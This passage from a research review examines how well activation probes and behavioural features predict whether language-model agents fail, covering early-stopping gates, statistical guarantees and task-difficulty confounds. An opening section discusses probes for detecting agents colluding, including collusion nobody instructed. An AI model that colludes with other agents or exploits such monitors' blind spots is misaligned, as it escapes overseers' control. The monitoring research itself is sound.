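The first probe looks perfect only when the instruction is in the context. The researchers removed the instruction and the private messages, kept the agents' public messages as they were, and computed the activations again. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.61, so it had relied mainly on the instruction and perhaps on the note about refusing. However, the shortened context is unlike anything in the probe's training data, which could also have lowered its score. The probe trained on free choices kept more of its score under the same change, so the change doesn't remove all the information a probe can use.

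The 0.73 result is the better evidence that activations carry information about the decision. But once the instruction is removed, the two groups differ only in the messages the agents wrote, so the natural baseline is a classifier that reads those messages.

Probes that detect an instruction to collude will miss collusion that nobody asked for. Rose and colleagues found some evidence of this. Their best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game in which agents were told to cheat together, but transferred only partly to environments where agents colluded without being told to.

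### What activations add once the cue is known

Length, difficulty and instructions all raise the same question, which is how much better one can predict the outcome from the activations if one already knows the cue. Conditional probing measures this directly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the cue alone and another on the cue and the activations together, and then take the difference:

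gain = performance(cue + activations) − performance(cue).

The more common comparison trains the second probe on the activations alone, which penalises them for lacking information the cue already provides. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* illustrates this with a sentence in which the word "record" occurs both as a noun and as a verb. A probe given each word without its context gets 75% of the parts of speech right. A probe on an invented representation, which encodes the part of speech only for words used in a less common way, gets 25%. Subtracting the first accuracy from the second gives −50 points, which suggests that the representation is useless. But a probe given both inputs gets 100%, 25 points more than the probe given only the words.

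The distinction changed a finding about RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Plain subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information already available from the word itself fades, while the information that depends on context persists into deeper layers.

Conditional probing gives the probe the cue along with the activations, so the probe gains nothing by finding a copy of the cue in the activations. Residualisation instead removes the cue from the activations and leaves the probe without it. Measured in log loss, the gain from adding the activations to the cue is the usable information they contain beyond it, in the sense defined for the maze probes.

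The choice of method probably matters little when comparing Di Cicco's probe with prompt length, because the probe is so far ahead. It would matter for the invented difficulty tiers, where the tier scores 0.87 and the probe 0.88. Subtraction gives 0.01 whether the probe merely detects the tier or also distinguishes problems within a tier. Adding the probe to the tier would gain nothing in the first case, but in the second the two together could do much better than either alone.

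In the July experiment, the label records which instruction the model received. Because the instruction determines the label, we know without training a probe that conditional probing would show zero gain from the activations, whatever they contain. Activations can add information about the label only if it varies among agents with the same prompt, as it does in the free-choice experiment.

Adding thousands of activations to a single cue can make a probe overfit and predict worse than the cue alone. One solution is to train the probe first and then add its score, computed on problems it hasn't seen, to the cues as a single number. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using two Qwen3 models that reason at length about mathematics problems. Their probe, a small transformer, uses activations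 from the model's reasoning to predict whether the final answer is correct.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A gradient-boosted classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe must beat the best such baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, and this one did not. But when they added the probe's score to the eleven features, the AUROC rose by more than chance would explain. The activations therefore contained some information that the text features missed, though the probe's advantage over those features was small.

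The probe's apparent gain depends on how well the baseline model uses the text cues. A logistic regression on the same eleven features scored lower than the boosted classifier, so using it as the baseline would have credited the probe with information that was available in the text. With either baseline, the probe would also get credit for any cue left out of the features.

In the same study, the researchers also tried to locate the step at which a failed attempt became unrecoverable. For the smaller model, a rule based only on length, which picks a step at a fixed fraction of the way through the reasoning, came within two steps of the right one 46.9% of the time. A probe trained for this task averaged 46.3% and didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs.

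## Stopping language-model agents that are predicted to fail

The simplest way for an overseer to act on a prediction of failure is to stop the run. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan and colleagues built a system that does this for agents in TextCraft (crafting) and WebShop (shopping). They measured how many tokens it saved while limiting how many runs it stopped that would have succeeded.

### How early the probe predicts failure

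Each of the six pairings of environment and model has 800 episodes. In WebShop, these come from 200 tasks with four attempts each. Episodes last up to 20 rounds in TextCraft and up to 10 in WebShop. Ruan and colleagues trained a separate failure probe for each of the first six rounds, using the episodes still running at that round.

| Pairing | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.86 at round 1 |
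| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81 at round 1 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 at round 1, 0.90 at round 3, above 0.92 later |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | near chance until after round 2 |

According to the paper's abstract, probes predict failure from the first round. The results for the two TextCraft pairings support this, but those for the two WebShop pairings do not. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that, even with a grouped split, early scores like these can reflect a task's difficulty more than the state of the run.

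The paper doesn't give success rates for the six pairings, so readers can't calculate the majority-class baseline or how much accuracy the probes add to it. The researchers chose a safety margin to suit about 114 successful episodes in a validation set of about 160. That would be a success rate of about 71%, but they don't say for which pairing.

### Activations and observable behaviour

The behaviour-only baseline, the five-feature surface scorer, is barely better than chance in the first round and becomes informative only around rounds 3 and 4, when many episodes have already finished. Ruan and colleagues put each predictor into the same stopping system and set it to keep 95% of successful episodes.

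| Tokens saved | Behaviour only | Probe only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 24.8% | 42.2% | 45.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 9.9% | 41.6% | 41.5% |

Adding the five behavioural features to the probe doesn't improve its predictions by more than noise. The probe clearly has information that these features lack, but they are a modest baseline. None of them describes the wording of the task, which predicted success well on coding problems, and a logistic regression can't combine them in complicated ways.

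In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) built a stronger behaviour-only predictor for agents that run on a laptop. They trained boosted decision trees on the ten lowest token probabilities at each step, the number of tokens, and the overlap between consecutive steps, which can reveal a loop. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7 in the early steps of question-answering and coding tasks, but with Qwen3-1.7B it did no better than chance on question answering. Behaviour also predicted little for that model in WebShop, so token probabilities may be a poor guide to failure in very small models.

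A third comparison covers customer-service agents. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) scored each run by how far its activations were from those of successful runs, which requires no examples of failure. The AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length and 0.716 for number of steps. When they removed the effect of length, the AUROC for activations fell to 0.679. A drop is expected because a run's score is the distance at its most unusual step, and a longer run has more chances to include one. Activations still seem to add information, but part of their lead came from length.

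### A limit on lost successes

Ruan and colleagues place a gate at each of the first six rounds, which stops the episode if the predicted risk of failure is above a threshold. A successful episode has to pass every gate it reaches. If two gates each pass 98% of successes, together they pass 98% when they stop the same ones and 96% when they stop different ones. Limiting how many successes each gate stops therefore doesn't determine how many are stopped in total.

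They choose the thresholds in two stages. In the first, each gate gets a budget, such as passing at least 95% of successes. A threshold that passes 95% of a small sample might pass fewer in future, so they use the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. If k of n successes pass, the bound is the value of p that solves

Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

If the true pass rate equaled the bound p, a result at least this good would occur only 5% of the time. With 114 successes, the bound is 95.9% if 113 pass and 94.6% if 112 pass. A gate with a 95% budget can therefore stop at most one of the 114.

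If all n pass, the sum reduces to pⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a bound of 0.05^(1/n). With 114 successes the bound is 97.4%, the highest any probe can reach with that sample. Solving for n gives the smallest sample that can support each budget.

| Budget | Successes needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 19 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |

In the second stage, the researchers try every combination of budgets. Each of the six gates can have one of the five budgets in the table or be switched off, which makes 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. They simulate each combination on separate validation tasks and keep those that let through at least the target share of successes plus a margin of two percentage points. They then choose the one that saves the most tokens and test it on the remaining 60% of tasks. If no combination qualifies, the system does not stop any agents.

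Only some of the 46,656 combinations are usable. The thresholds come from about 160 episodes, counting both successes and failures, which is too few for any gate to support a budget of 99%. A gate can support 98% only if 93% of the episodes succeed. In practice, nearly every gate is either off or has a budget of 85%, 90% or 95%.

The margin matters because the combination that scores best out of thousands does so partly by luck. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the researchers repeated the procedure on 20 random splits. The chosen system missed its target on up to 12 splits without the margin, depending on the target, and on at most four with it.

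### What stopping saves

All the savings below come from the probe combined with the behavioural features and are averaged over 20 splits. The percentages at the top are targets for the share of successful episodes to keep.

| Tokens saved | One gate, 90% | Six gates, 90% | Six gates, 95% | Six gates, 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% | 31.6% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% | 6.9% |
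| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% | 11.3% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% | 26.4% |

The average share of successes kept was always within 2.4 points of the target. The savings varied a lot between splits, especially at strict targets. For Llama in TextCraft with a 97% target, the standard deviation was 7.1 points, larger than the saving.

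Six gates do better than one in every case, but the bound may exaggerate their advantage. If only 30 successes reach a gate, it can stop only one of them, even with the loosest budget of 85%. A single gate therefore keeps about 97% of successes when the user would have accepted 90%. Six gates can stop one each, which uses more of the allowance. This could help explain the 8.3% for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, which is surprisingly low for a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 by round 3.

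More importantly, Ruan and colleagues don't test a baseline that has no predictor and just a lower limit on the number of rounds. If successful TextCraft episodes rarely need more than ten rounds, halving the limit of 20 would save tokens with almost no loss of successes, and part of the 60.2% would not be due to the probe. In Pham and colleagues' coding experiment, the agent was allowed 100 steps but never succeeded after step 60, so they didn't count the steps after 60 as savings.

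They also tested the system in ALFWorld, a harder environment where agents do household tasks described in text. They report success counts for ALFWorld, so the baselines are known.

| | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 250 of 477 | 106 of 477 |
| Majority-class accuracy | 52% | 78% |
| Probe's AUROC | 0.815 | 0.764 |
| Probe's accuracy (estimate) | 74% | 80% |
| Tokens saved, 95% target | 10.7% | 2.4% |

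The accuracy estimates depend on the same assumptions as the estimate for Di Cicco's probe. The two AUROCs are similar, but the probe would beat the majority rule by about 22 points for one model and two points for the other.

The savings also differ, but for another reason. With a fifth of the tasks used to set thresholds, Qwen3-1.7B would have about 21 successes among them. That is enough for a budget of 85% only if a gate stops none of those successes. Each gate can then stop only the few episodes that look worse than all of them. The researchers call this failing safe, since the system stops almost nothing when it has too little evidence. A user with this agent would keep nearly all its successes but save almost nothing.

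### The price of a guarantee

The margin is only a rule of thumb. For a formal guarantee, Ruan and colleagues propose fixing the whole system, running it once on new episodes, and calculating the same lower bound for the share of successes that pass all the gates. The earlier search can't bias this result because it didn't use those episodes. The savings in the table come from systems chosen with the margin, without this extra test.

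To be certified as keeping 90% of successful runs, a system tested on 114 of them may stop at most five. A system that really keeps 90% will stop about 11 on average and pass the test only 2% of the time. One that keeps 95% passes about half the time, and one that keeps 97% passes 87% of the time. So for the best pairing, a user who wants a certified 90% should expect savings closer to 32% than to 60%.

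The researchers describe the certificate as exact and free of assumptions about how the scores are distributed, but it assumes that episodes are independent. In TextCraft, 160 episodes come from only 20 tasks. If successful attempts at the same task always passed or failed the gates together, there would be at most 20 independent cases, and the highest figure they could support would be 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. The right figure is probably between 86% and 97.4%. An overseer who expects new tasks should collect one attempt at each of many tasks.

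Collecting enough successes can also take many attempts. Qwen3-1.7B, which succeeds 22% of the time in ALFWorld, needs about 1,350 attempts to produce the 299 successes required for a 99% guarantee.

### The cost of each mistake

Accuracy counts the two possible mistakes equally, but they rarely cost the same. Letting a failing run continue wastes the rest of its tokens. Stopping a run that would have succeeded saves those tokens and loses the result. If a success is worth V and finishing the run costs c, stopping pays when

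chance of success < c / V.

Suppose finishing a run costs 10 cents. If a success is worth a dollar, the overseer should stop only runs with less than a 10% chance of success. If a success is worth 15 cents, the overseer should stop any run with less than a 67% chance. The 0.5 threshold used to compute accuracy is right only when a success is worth twice the remaining cost.

The same stopping system can therefore be very useful to one user and harmful to another. Suppose a user has an endless supply of similar tasks and cares only about successes per token. With Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, keeping 90% of successes for 39.8% of the tokens gives 0.90/0.398 = 2.3 times as many successes per token. Keeping 95% gives only 1.7 times as many, so the 90% target is better for this user. With Llama in WebShop, the model and environment that gain least at the 90% target, the figure is 1.2. But if a user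 needs every task done, the same target does harm, because an agent that would have solved 70 tasks out of 100 now solves 63.

Training data adds a further cost. Ruan and colleagues calculate that a system pays for itself after

N = (cost of the training data) / (average saving per episode − monitoring cost per episode)

episodes. If the data cost as much as 800 ordinary episodes and monitoring is free, N is about 1,330 when the system saves 60.2% and 4,650 when it saves 17.2%. They haven't measured the monitoring cost, and extracting activations isn't free.

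The savings a study reports also depend on how it counts runs that were stopped but would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues count the tokens such a run would still have used as saved, while Pham and colleagues count the energy it has already used as wasted, because it no longer produces a result. On this stricter measure, Pham and colleagues' system reduced wasted energy by 15–20% while losing under 5% of successes. Stopping runs too readily in the early steps could increase the total waste.

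The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate of failure. Naagarajan and Streif set their detector to flag 10% of successful runs. If it also flagged half of the failures, about 98% of its flags would be correct in their data, where 90% of runs fail. If only 5% of runs failed, 21% of its flags would be correct, and an overseer who acted on every flag would stop nearly four successful runs for each failing one. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to decide which runs a person should review first.

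### Correcting a run instead of stopping it

Stopping a run can't turn a failure into a success, so an overseer might instead warn the agent, or undo its last action so it can try again. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested both, intervening when a small language model trained to judge an agent's steps predicted failure. This predictor had an AUROC of 0.94.

Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails without help, r the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then

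change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B in ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervening should help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the success rate did rise. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several sources, the same predictor did great harm to one agent. MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly on its own and 35–38% with the interventions, even though the predictor's AUROC for this agent was 0.90. GLM-4.7, another model, lost at most four points. The agents evidently differ in how well they cope with an interruption, which the predictor's AUROC doesn't measure. (Stopping is the case where r = 0, so its only benefit is the compute it saves.)

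### Labelling each step

Knowing which step went wrong helps in correcting a run, but labels based on the final outcome can't identify that step. *From Actions to Understanding* uses step-by-step labels for a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B agent in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text environment with elementary science tasks.

The researchers estimated each step's reward by averaging over sampled continuations, then compared it with the estimates for known successful and failing steps. Roughly, they labeled a step a success if its estimate was above the lowest 10% for successful steps and within the highest 10% for failing ones. They used the reverse rule to label failures. Under the method's assumptions, this mislabels at most 10% of the steps of each kind. Steps that fit neither rule get no label, which leaves out the ambiguous cases that an overseer monitoring a live run also has to judge.

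The probes' accuracy in ALFWorld averaged 78% across four layers and nine steps, ranging from 60% to 95%. The paper gives no majority-class baseline, but its results suggest one of 50%. Every accuracy is a multiple of 5%, and the accuracies and F1 scores together fit a test of ten successes and ten failures at each step. The probes' average would be clearly above that baseline, but individual scores are imprecise, since a 75% score on 20 cases has a standard error of almost ten points.

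The ScienceWorld scores are higher, with many at 100%, but the baseline also seems to be much higher. The paper reports F1 scores below 1 next to accuracies of 100%, which is impossible, but most of the numbers fit if the F1 tables for familiar and unfamiliar tasks have been swapped. If so, two of the probes at step 3 on familiar tasks have an accuracy of 93% and an F1 of 0.67, which implies that always predicting failure would be right 86–93% of the time. At step 8 on unfamiliar tasks, all four probes have an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of 0.86, so they identified no failures correctly, and always predicting success would have done at least as well.

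The researchers also tried to correct the agent by adding a "success" direction to its activations at step 3 in ScienceWorld. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, or about four tasks if they tested on the 360 familiar ones. An increase that small could easily be due to chance.

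## Repeated runs of the same task

An agent may fail because it made a mistake on that attempt or because the task is too hard for it. Restarting can help after a mistake, but it wastes tokens if the task is too hard. A probe can predict failure well across many tasks without distinguishing these two causes. Grouped splits don't prevent this, because a probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common and recognise hard tasks it wasn't trained on.

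Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues separated the two cases using repeated runs of the same model on the same task. If some runs succeed and others fail, the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference.

### Two tasks and 100 pairs

In one example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the easy task nine times and the hard task once. A predictor that ignored what happened in each run and used only the task's failure rate would score every run of the easy task 0.1 and every run of the hard task 0.9. Matching each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs.

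| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Does the failed run score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Yes |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | No |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |

Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. This pooled AUROC compares runs from all tasks together. The within-task AUROC uses only pairs from the same task, which are the last two rows. The predictor distinguishes between tasks but not between runs of the same task, so these pairs are all ties and the within-task AUROC is 0.50.

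In general,

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross,

where A_cross is the AUROC for pairs from different tasks and w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. If task u has P_u failed runs and N_u successful ones, then

w = Σ P_u N_u / (Σ P_u × Σ N_u).

In the example, w is 18/100 and A_cross is 81.0/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

With more tasks, w becomes tiny. If T tasks have equally many runs, w is at most 1/T, and it reaches that limit only if the agent fails every task equally often. The researchers used five collections. (Where several models attempted a task, they compare only runs by the same model, so each pairing of model and task counts separately.)

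| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Pairings with both outcomes | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 926 | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 1,741 | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 500 | 0.009% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 203 | 0.068% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 1 | 174 | at most 0.2% |

LiveClawBench covers ten domains, and the other four collections are all coding tasks. The last value of w is the 1/T limit because the paper gives no figure. The ratio of w to its limit is the share of the variation in outcomes that occurs within tasks. For Laguna, w is about a third of its 0.2% limit, so about two-thirds of the variation is between tasks.

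If a predictor for Laguna improved from guessing to perfection on same-task pairs and didn't change on the others, its pooled AUROC would rise by 0.00034. A high pooled score can still come from detecting failures rather than from task difficulty. A monitor that detected every failing run would also rank failures above successes across tasks, so its pooled AUROC would be 1. But a pooled score can't show whether a predictor detects failing runs or only recognizes difficult tasks.

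### Predicting from the task alone

The difficulty-only predictor scores each run by how often the same model failed the same task. On the SWE-agent runs, its pooled AUROC is 0.945 and its within-task AUROC is 0.500.

(The two figures come from slightly different scores. For the pooled AUROC, the failure rate leaves out the run that the predictor is scoring, so that the run's own outcome can't help. Within a task, leaving it out would give an AUROC of 0. In the easy task above, the failed run would score 0 because the other nine all succeeded, while each successful run would score 1/9.)

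An overseer has no such record for a new task. A predictor that used only the task's description and the name of the software project reached an AUROC of 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. Task information was much more predictive on LiveClawBench, whose designers had sorted the tasks into three difficulty levels. Agents failed 31%, 71% and 96% of runs at the three levels. A predictor using the level and domain reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826, higher than the 0.73 to 0.75 from the agent's behaviour.

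LiveClawBench also allows a test similar to conditional probing. The test measures how much the current run adds to the prediction when the outcomes of the same model's other attempts at the task are already known. The first row below follows from the 58.2% failure rate.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.50 | 0.243 | 0.680 |
| Current run only | 0.726 | 0.211 | 0.606 |
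| Other attempts only | 0.894 | 0.103 | 0.350 |
| Both | 0.923 | 0.103 | 0.340 |

Knowing the other attempts lowers log loss by 0.33. Adding the current run lowers it by another 0.01, which is a small gain for a predictor that uses the complete run, including its end.

### What an agent's behaviour reveals, turn by turn

To make predictions during a run, the researchers used features such as message lengths, error messages, repetition and the variety of tools. In their results for SWE-agent, these features became more predictive as the run went on.

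| Turns observed | Runs still going | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Fewer than half of the runs last 20 turns, so the later rows cover a different set of runs from the earlier ones, which could contribute to the increase. Among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 at turn 1 to 0.598 at turn 10.

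On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67. The predictors for the two collections look about equally good early in a run if only the pooled scores are considered. Using SWE-rebench's eight features on the SWE-agent runs changed the SWE-agent scores by at most 0.035, so the choice of features doesn't explain the difference between the collections.

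The strength of the agent might explain the difference between SWE-rebench and the SWE-agent runs. SWE-rebench uses a 480-billion-parameter model, while the SWE-agent runs come from three Llama-3 models. Among those three, within-task AUROC at turn 10 was 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, AUROC was lower for stronger models (a correlation of −0.66). It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Each model has only about 60 same-task pairs, so its AUROC has a standard error of nearly 0.08. The results for the two strongest models are therefore consistent with the chance level of 0.5, but the result for the weakest is well above it. Perhaps weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a broken command, while strong agents fail by submitting a plausible but wrong solution.

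Methods from other groups did no better early in a run. EarlyEval, a published system for predicting outcomes, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had acted. All runs of a task are identical at that point, so the within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500. The within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and still below 0.58 at the end of the run, when the pooled AUROC had reached 0.77.

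The researchers also rebuilt Automata, which represents a run as a path through a finite set of states, and found a leak in its original evaluation. The original version made predictions after a fixed fraction of each run. An overseer can't do this, because the length of a run isn't known until it ends. The number of turns in that fraction also reveals the total length. Automata scored 0.630 at the 25% mark but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. Predicting from the final length alone scored 0.614.

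### Probes on two coding agents

An agent's activations might show that a run is failing before its behaviour does. To test this, the researchers needed models with public weights and the exact tokens of each run. Silva, Tu and Monperrus had already published suitable runs in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026). These runs, by Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, include up to ten attempts at each of 500 real software tasks.

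Silva and colleagues had trained linear probes on these models to predict whether the code at a given step passed its tests. Their AUROC reached 0.83 with a grouped split. Other probes predicted the state of the code better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model anticipates its edits. But code for an easy task is more likely to be correct at any step, so difficulty could contribute to both results. Control probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. This shows that the original probes weren't finding patterns in noise, but it can't rule out difficulty, because shuffling also breaks the link between a task and its outcomes.

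Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues instead predicted whether the run would succeed. They replayed each run's tokens through the model up to the end of turn 1, 3, 5 or 10. At each point they recorded the 2,048 activations at the last token the agent had written, in layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 of 40. They fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty for each combination of turn and layer, which makes 16 probes per model. They split the data by task and chose the penalty strength with nested cross-validation.

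| | Laguna-XS.2 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with both outcomes | 142 | 174 |
| Average within-task AUROC | 0.513 | 0.509 |
| Probes significantly above 0.5 | none | one, at 0.551 |

They ran several checks to see whether a fault in the method had hidden a signal. The probe scored 1.000 when given a feature that encodes the outcome, and close to 0.5 with random noise or shuffled labels. Probes on the same activations also identified the software project with an AUROC of up to 1.00 and predicted the length of the run so far with an R² of up to 0.98. So the method can find strong signals, but a planted weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.6, say, would have been a more demanding check.

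The researchers also fitted a length baseline that uses only the position of the last token, the logarithm of that position, and the number of turns. On the Laguna runs, its pooled AUROC was higher than the best probe's by 0.071, 0.093, 0.055 and 0.029 at the four turns, but its within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503. Early in a run, the position of the last token probably depends mostly on the length of the task description, which is the same for all runs of a task. The position can therefore help rank tasks but not runs of the same task.

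How large a signal could the probes have missed? The standard error of the within-task AUROC for Laguna was 0.0193. At the usual 5% significance level, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a score of

0.5 + (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.0193 = 0.554.

The researchers conclude that they can rule out values of about 0.554 or more. Strictly, this figure describes what the test could detect, not which values the data exclude, but a 95% interval around the average of 0.513 has nearly the same upper limit, 0.551. A weaker signal, such as 0.53, remains possible.

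The result covers only linear probes on two models, at four layers and one token per turn, during the first ten turns, but the median run in this collection has 55 steps for Laguna and 39 for Qwen. Predictors that used behaviour over complete runs reached a within-task AUROC of 0.656, so differences between runs appear eventually, and probes on later turns might detect them.

For Laguna, the researchers also left out every run longer than 16,000 tokens, to save memory. This probably excluded many runs, since the median run in the whole collection, which includes a second benchmark, is 36,000 tokens long. An overseer at turn 5 can't apply the same limit, because the final length of a run is still unknown. If long runs fail differently from short ones, for example by going in circles, the probes had little chance to learn the difference.

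The training method could also have hurt the probes' results. The probes learned from all tasks together, and outcomes vary mostly between tasks, so training mainly rewarded them for detecting task difficulty. On the SWE-agent runs, the researchers trained a behaviour-based predictor only on pairs of runs from the same task. It reached 0.547 at turn 5, hardly better than the ordinary predictor's 0.543. A probe on activations might gain more from such training.

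### The same result for mathematical reasoning

A month earlier, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) had made the same argument about language models that reason through mathematics problems. Several studies had reported AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95 for probes that predict whether a model's answer will be correct. One of these probes reached 0.84 from the first four tokens. That study used one attempt per problem, so it had no same-problem pairs and w is zero.

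Bulut rebuilt the probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using a public collection with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. The within-problem scores come from the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. These problems account for 94% of all failures.

| Tokens generated | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
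| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The pooled score at four tokens matches the published one, but when runs of the same problem are compared, the probe does no better than chance (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). The pooled score falls quickly as the model writes more. Bulut explains that the first few tokens still carry information about the question, which fades as the answer proceeds. If so, the probe was detecting how difficult the question was rather than how the answer was going.

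Knowing very little about a problem's difficulty is enough to match the published scores. Bulut took 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each was correct from whether the model's other attempts at the same problem were correct. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt.

Bulut also tried to train a probe for the differences between attempts by subtracting each problem's average activations before training, which removes anything shared by all attempts at a problem. The probe scored 0.490 at four tokens and 0.556 at 32, where its 95% interval of 0.522 to 0.588 excludes chance.

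Separate probes for each problem showed where a stronger signal was. Three of the 22 problems had scores of 0.78 to 0.92 after only four tokens. In two of them, the failed answers were four to six times shorter than the correct ones, because the model had answered without reasoning first. So a probe can sometimes detect a bad start, but these three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. (Bulut ran both of these analyses after seeing the main results, so they need confirmation on new data.)

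But difficulty doesn't explain every probe result. Subhnil and colleagues restarted two Qwen3 models from many points in their failed attempts to see whether they could still have succeeded. They call a failure a capability gap if the model had almost no chance from the beginning, and a near miss if it could still have succeeded at every point they checked. They tested a probe for correctness at the end of each attempt. With the larger model, the probe missed about 80% of the capability gaps and 47% of the near misses, whereas a probe that detected only difficulty should have flagged capability gaps most reliably.

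This probe is non-linear and makes its prediction when the reasoning is complete, so its results don't conflict with the weak results at the start of a run. The failures a probe detects also depend on its training. A second probe, trained on the same activations but with different labels and other changes, reversed the order of near misses and failures that became hopeless partway through.

### What this means for the stopping system

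The largest token savings by Ruan and colleagues were in TextCraft, where a probe predicted Qwen-2.5-7B's failures with an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. With eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, at most 1% of the pairs come from the same task. (In WebShop, with 200 tasks, the limit is 0.5%.)

If w is 1%, a pooled AUROC of 0.86 requires a cross-task AUROC of 0.864 if the probe is no better than chance at ranking runs of the same task, and 0.859 if it ranks them perfectly. Both values are equally plausible, so the pooled score can't show whether the probe detects which runs of a task will fail or only which tasks are hard. The paper doesn't report a within-task AUROC. TextCraft tasks differ in how many steps their recipes need, which the agent can see from the start, so difficulty probably accounts for at least part of the score.

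The existing data could probably answer the question. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for how much the within-task AUROC varies by chance,

√(Σ P_u N_u (P_u + N_u + 1)/12) / Σ P_u N_u.

Suppose 40 of the 100 tasks each have four successes and four failures, and the agent always solves or always fails each of the others. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 0.034. A within-task AUROC of 0.6 would be about three standard deviations above chance, and one of 0.86 would be more than ten.

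If an overseer gets each task once and can't tell in advance which ones are hard, stopping runs early saves tokens whether the probe detects hard tasks or bad runs. But the probe should then be compared with a predictor that estimates difficulty before the agent starts, which would save the first round as well. Which of the two the probe detects matters even more if the overseer wants to use the saved tokens for a second attempt, as Ruan and colleagues suggest. In the two-task example, a second run of the hard task again has a 10% chance of success, however early the overseer stopped the first.

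### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these uses in a simulation where an overseer tries to solve as many different tasks as possible with a fixed budget of tokens. Whenever the overseer picks a task, the simulation draws one of that task's recorded runs at random, deducts the tokens the run used and reveals the outcome. If the run solved the task, the simulation removes the task from the pool.

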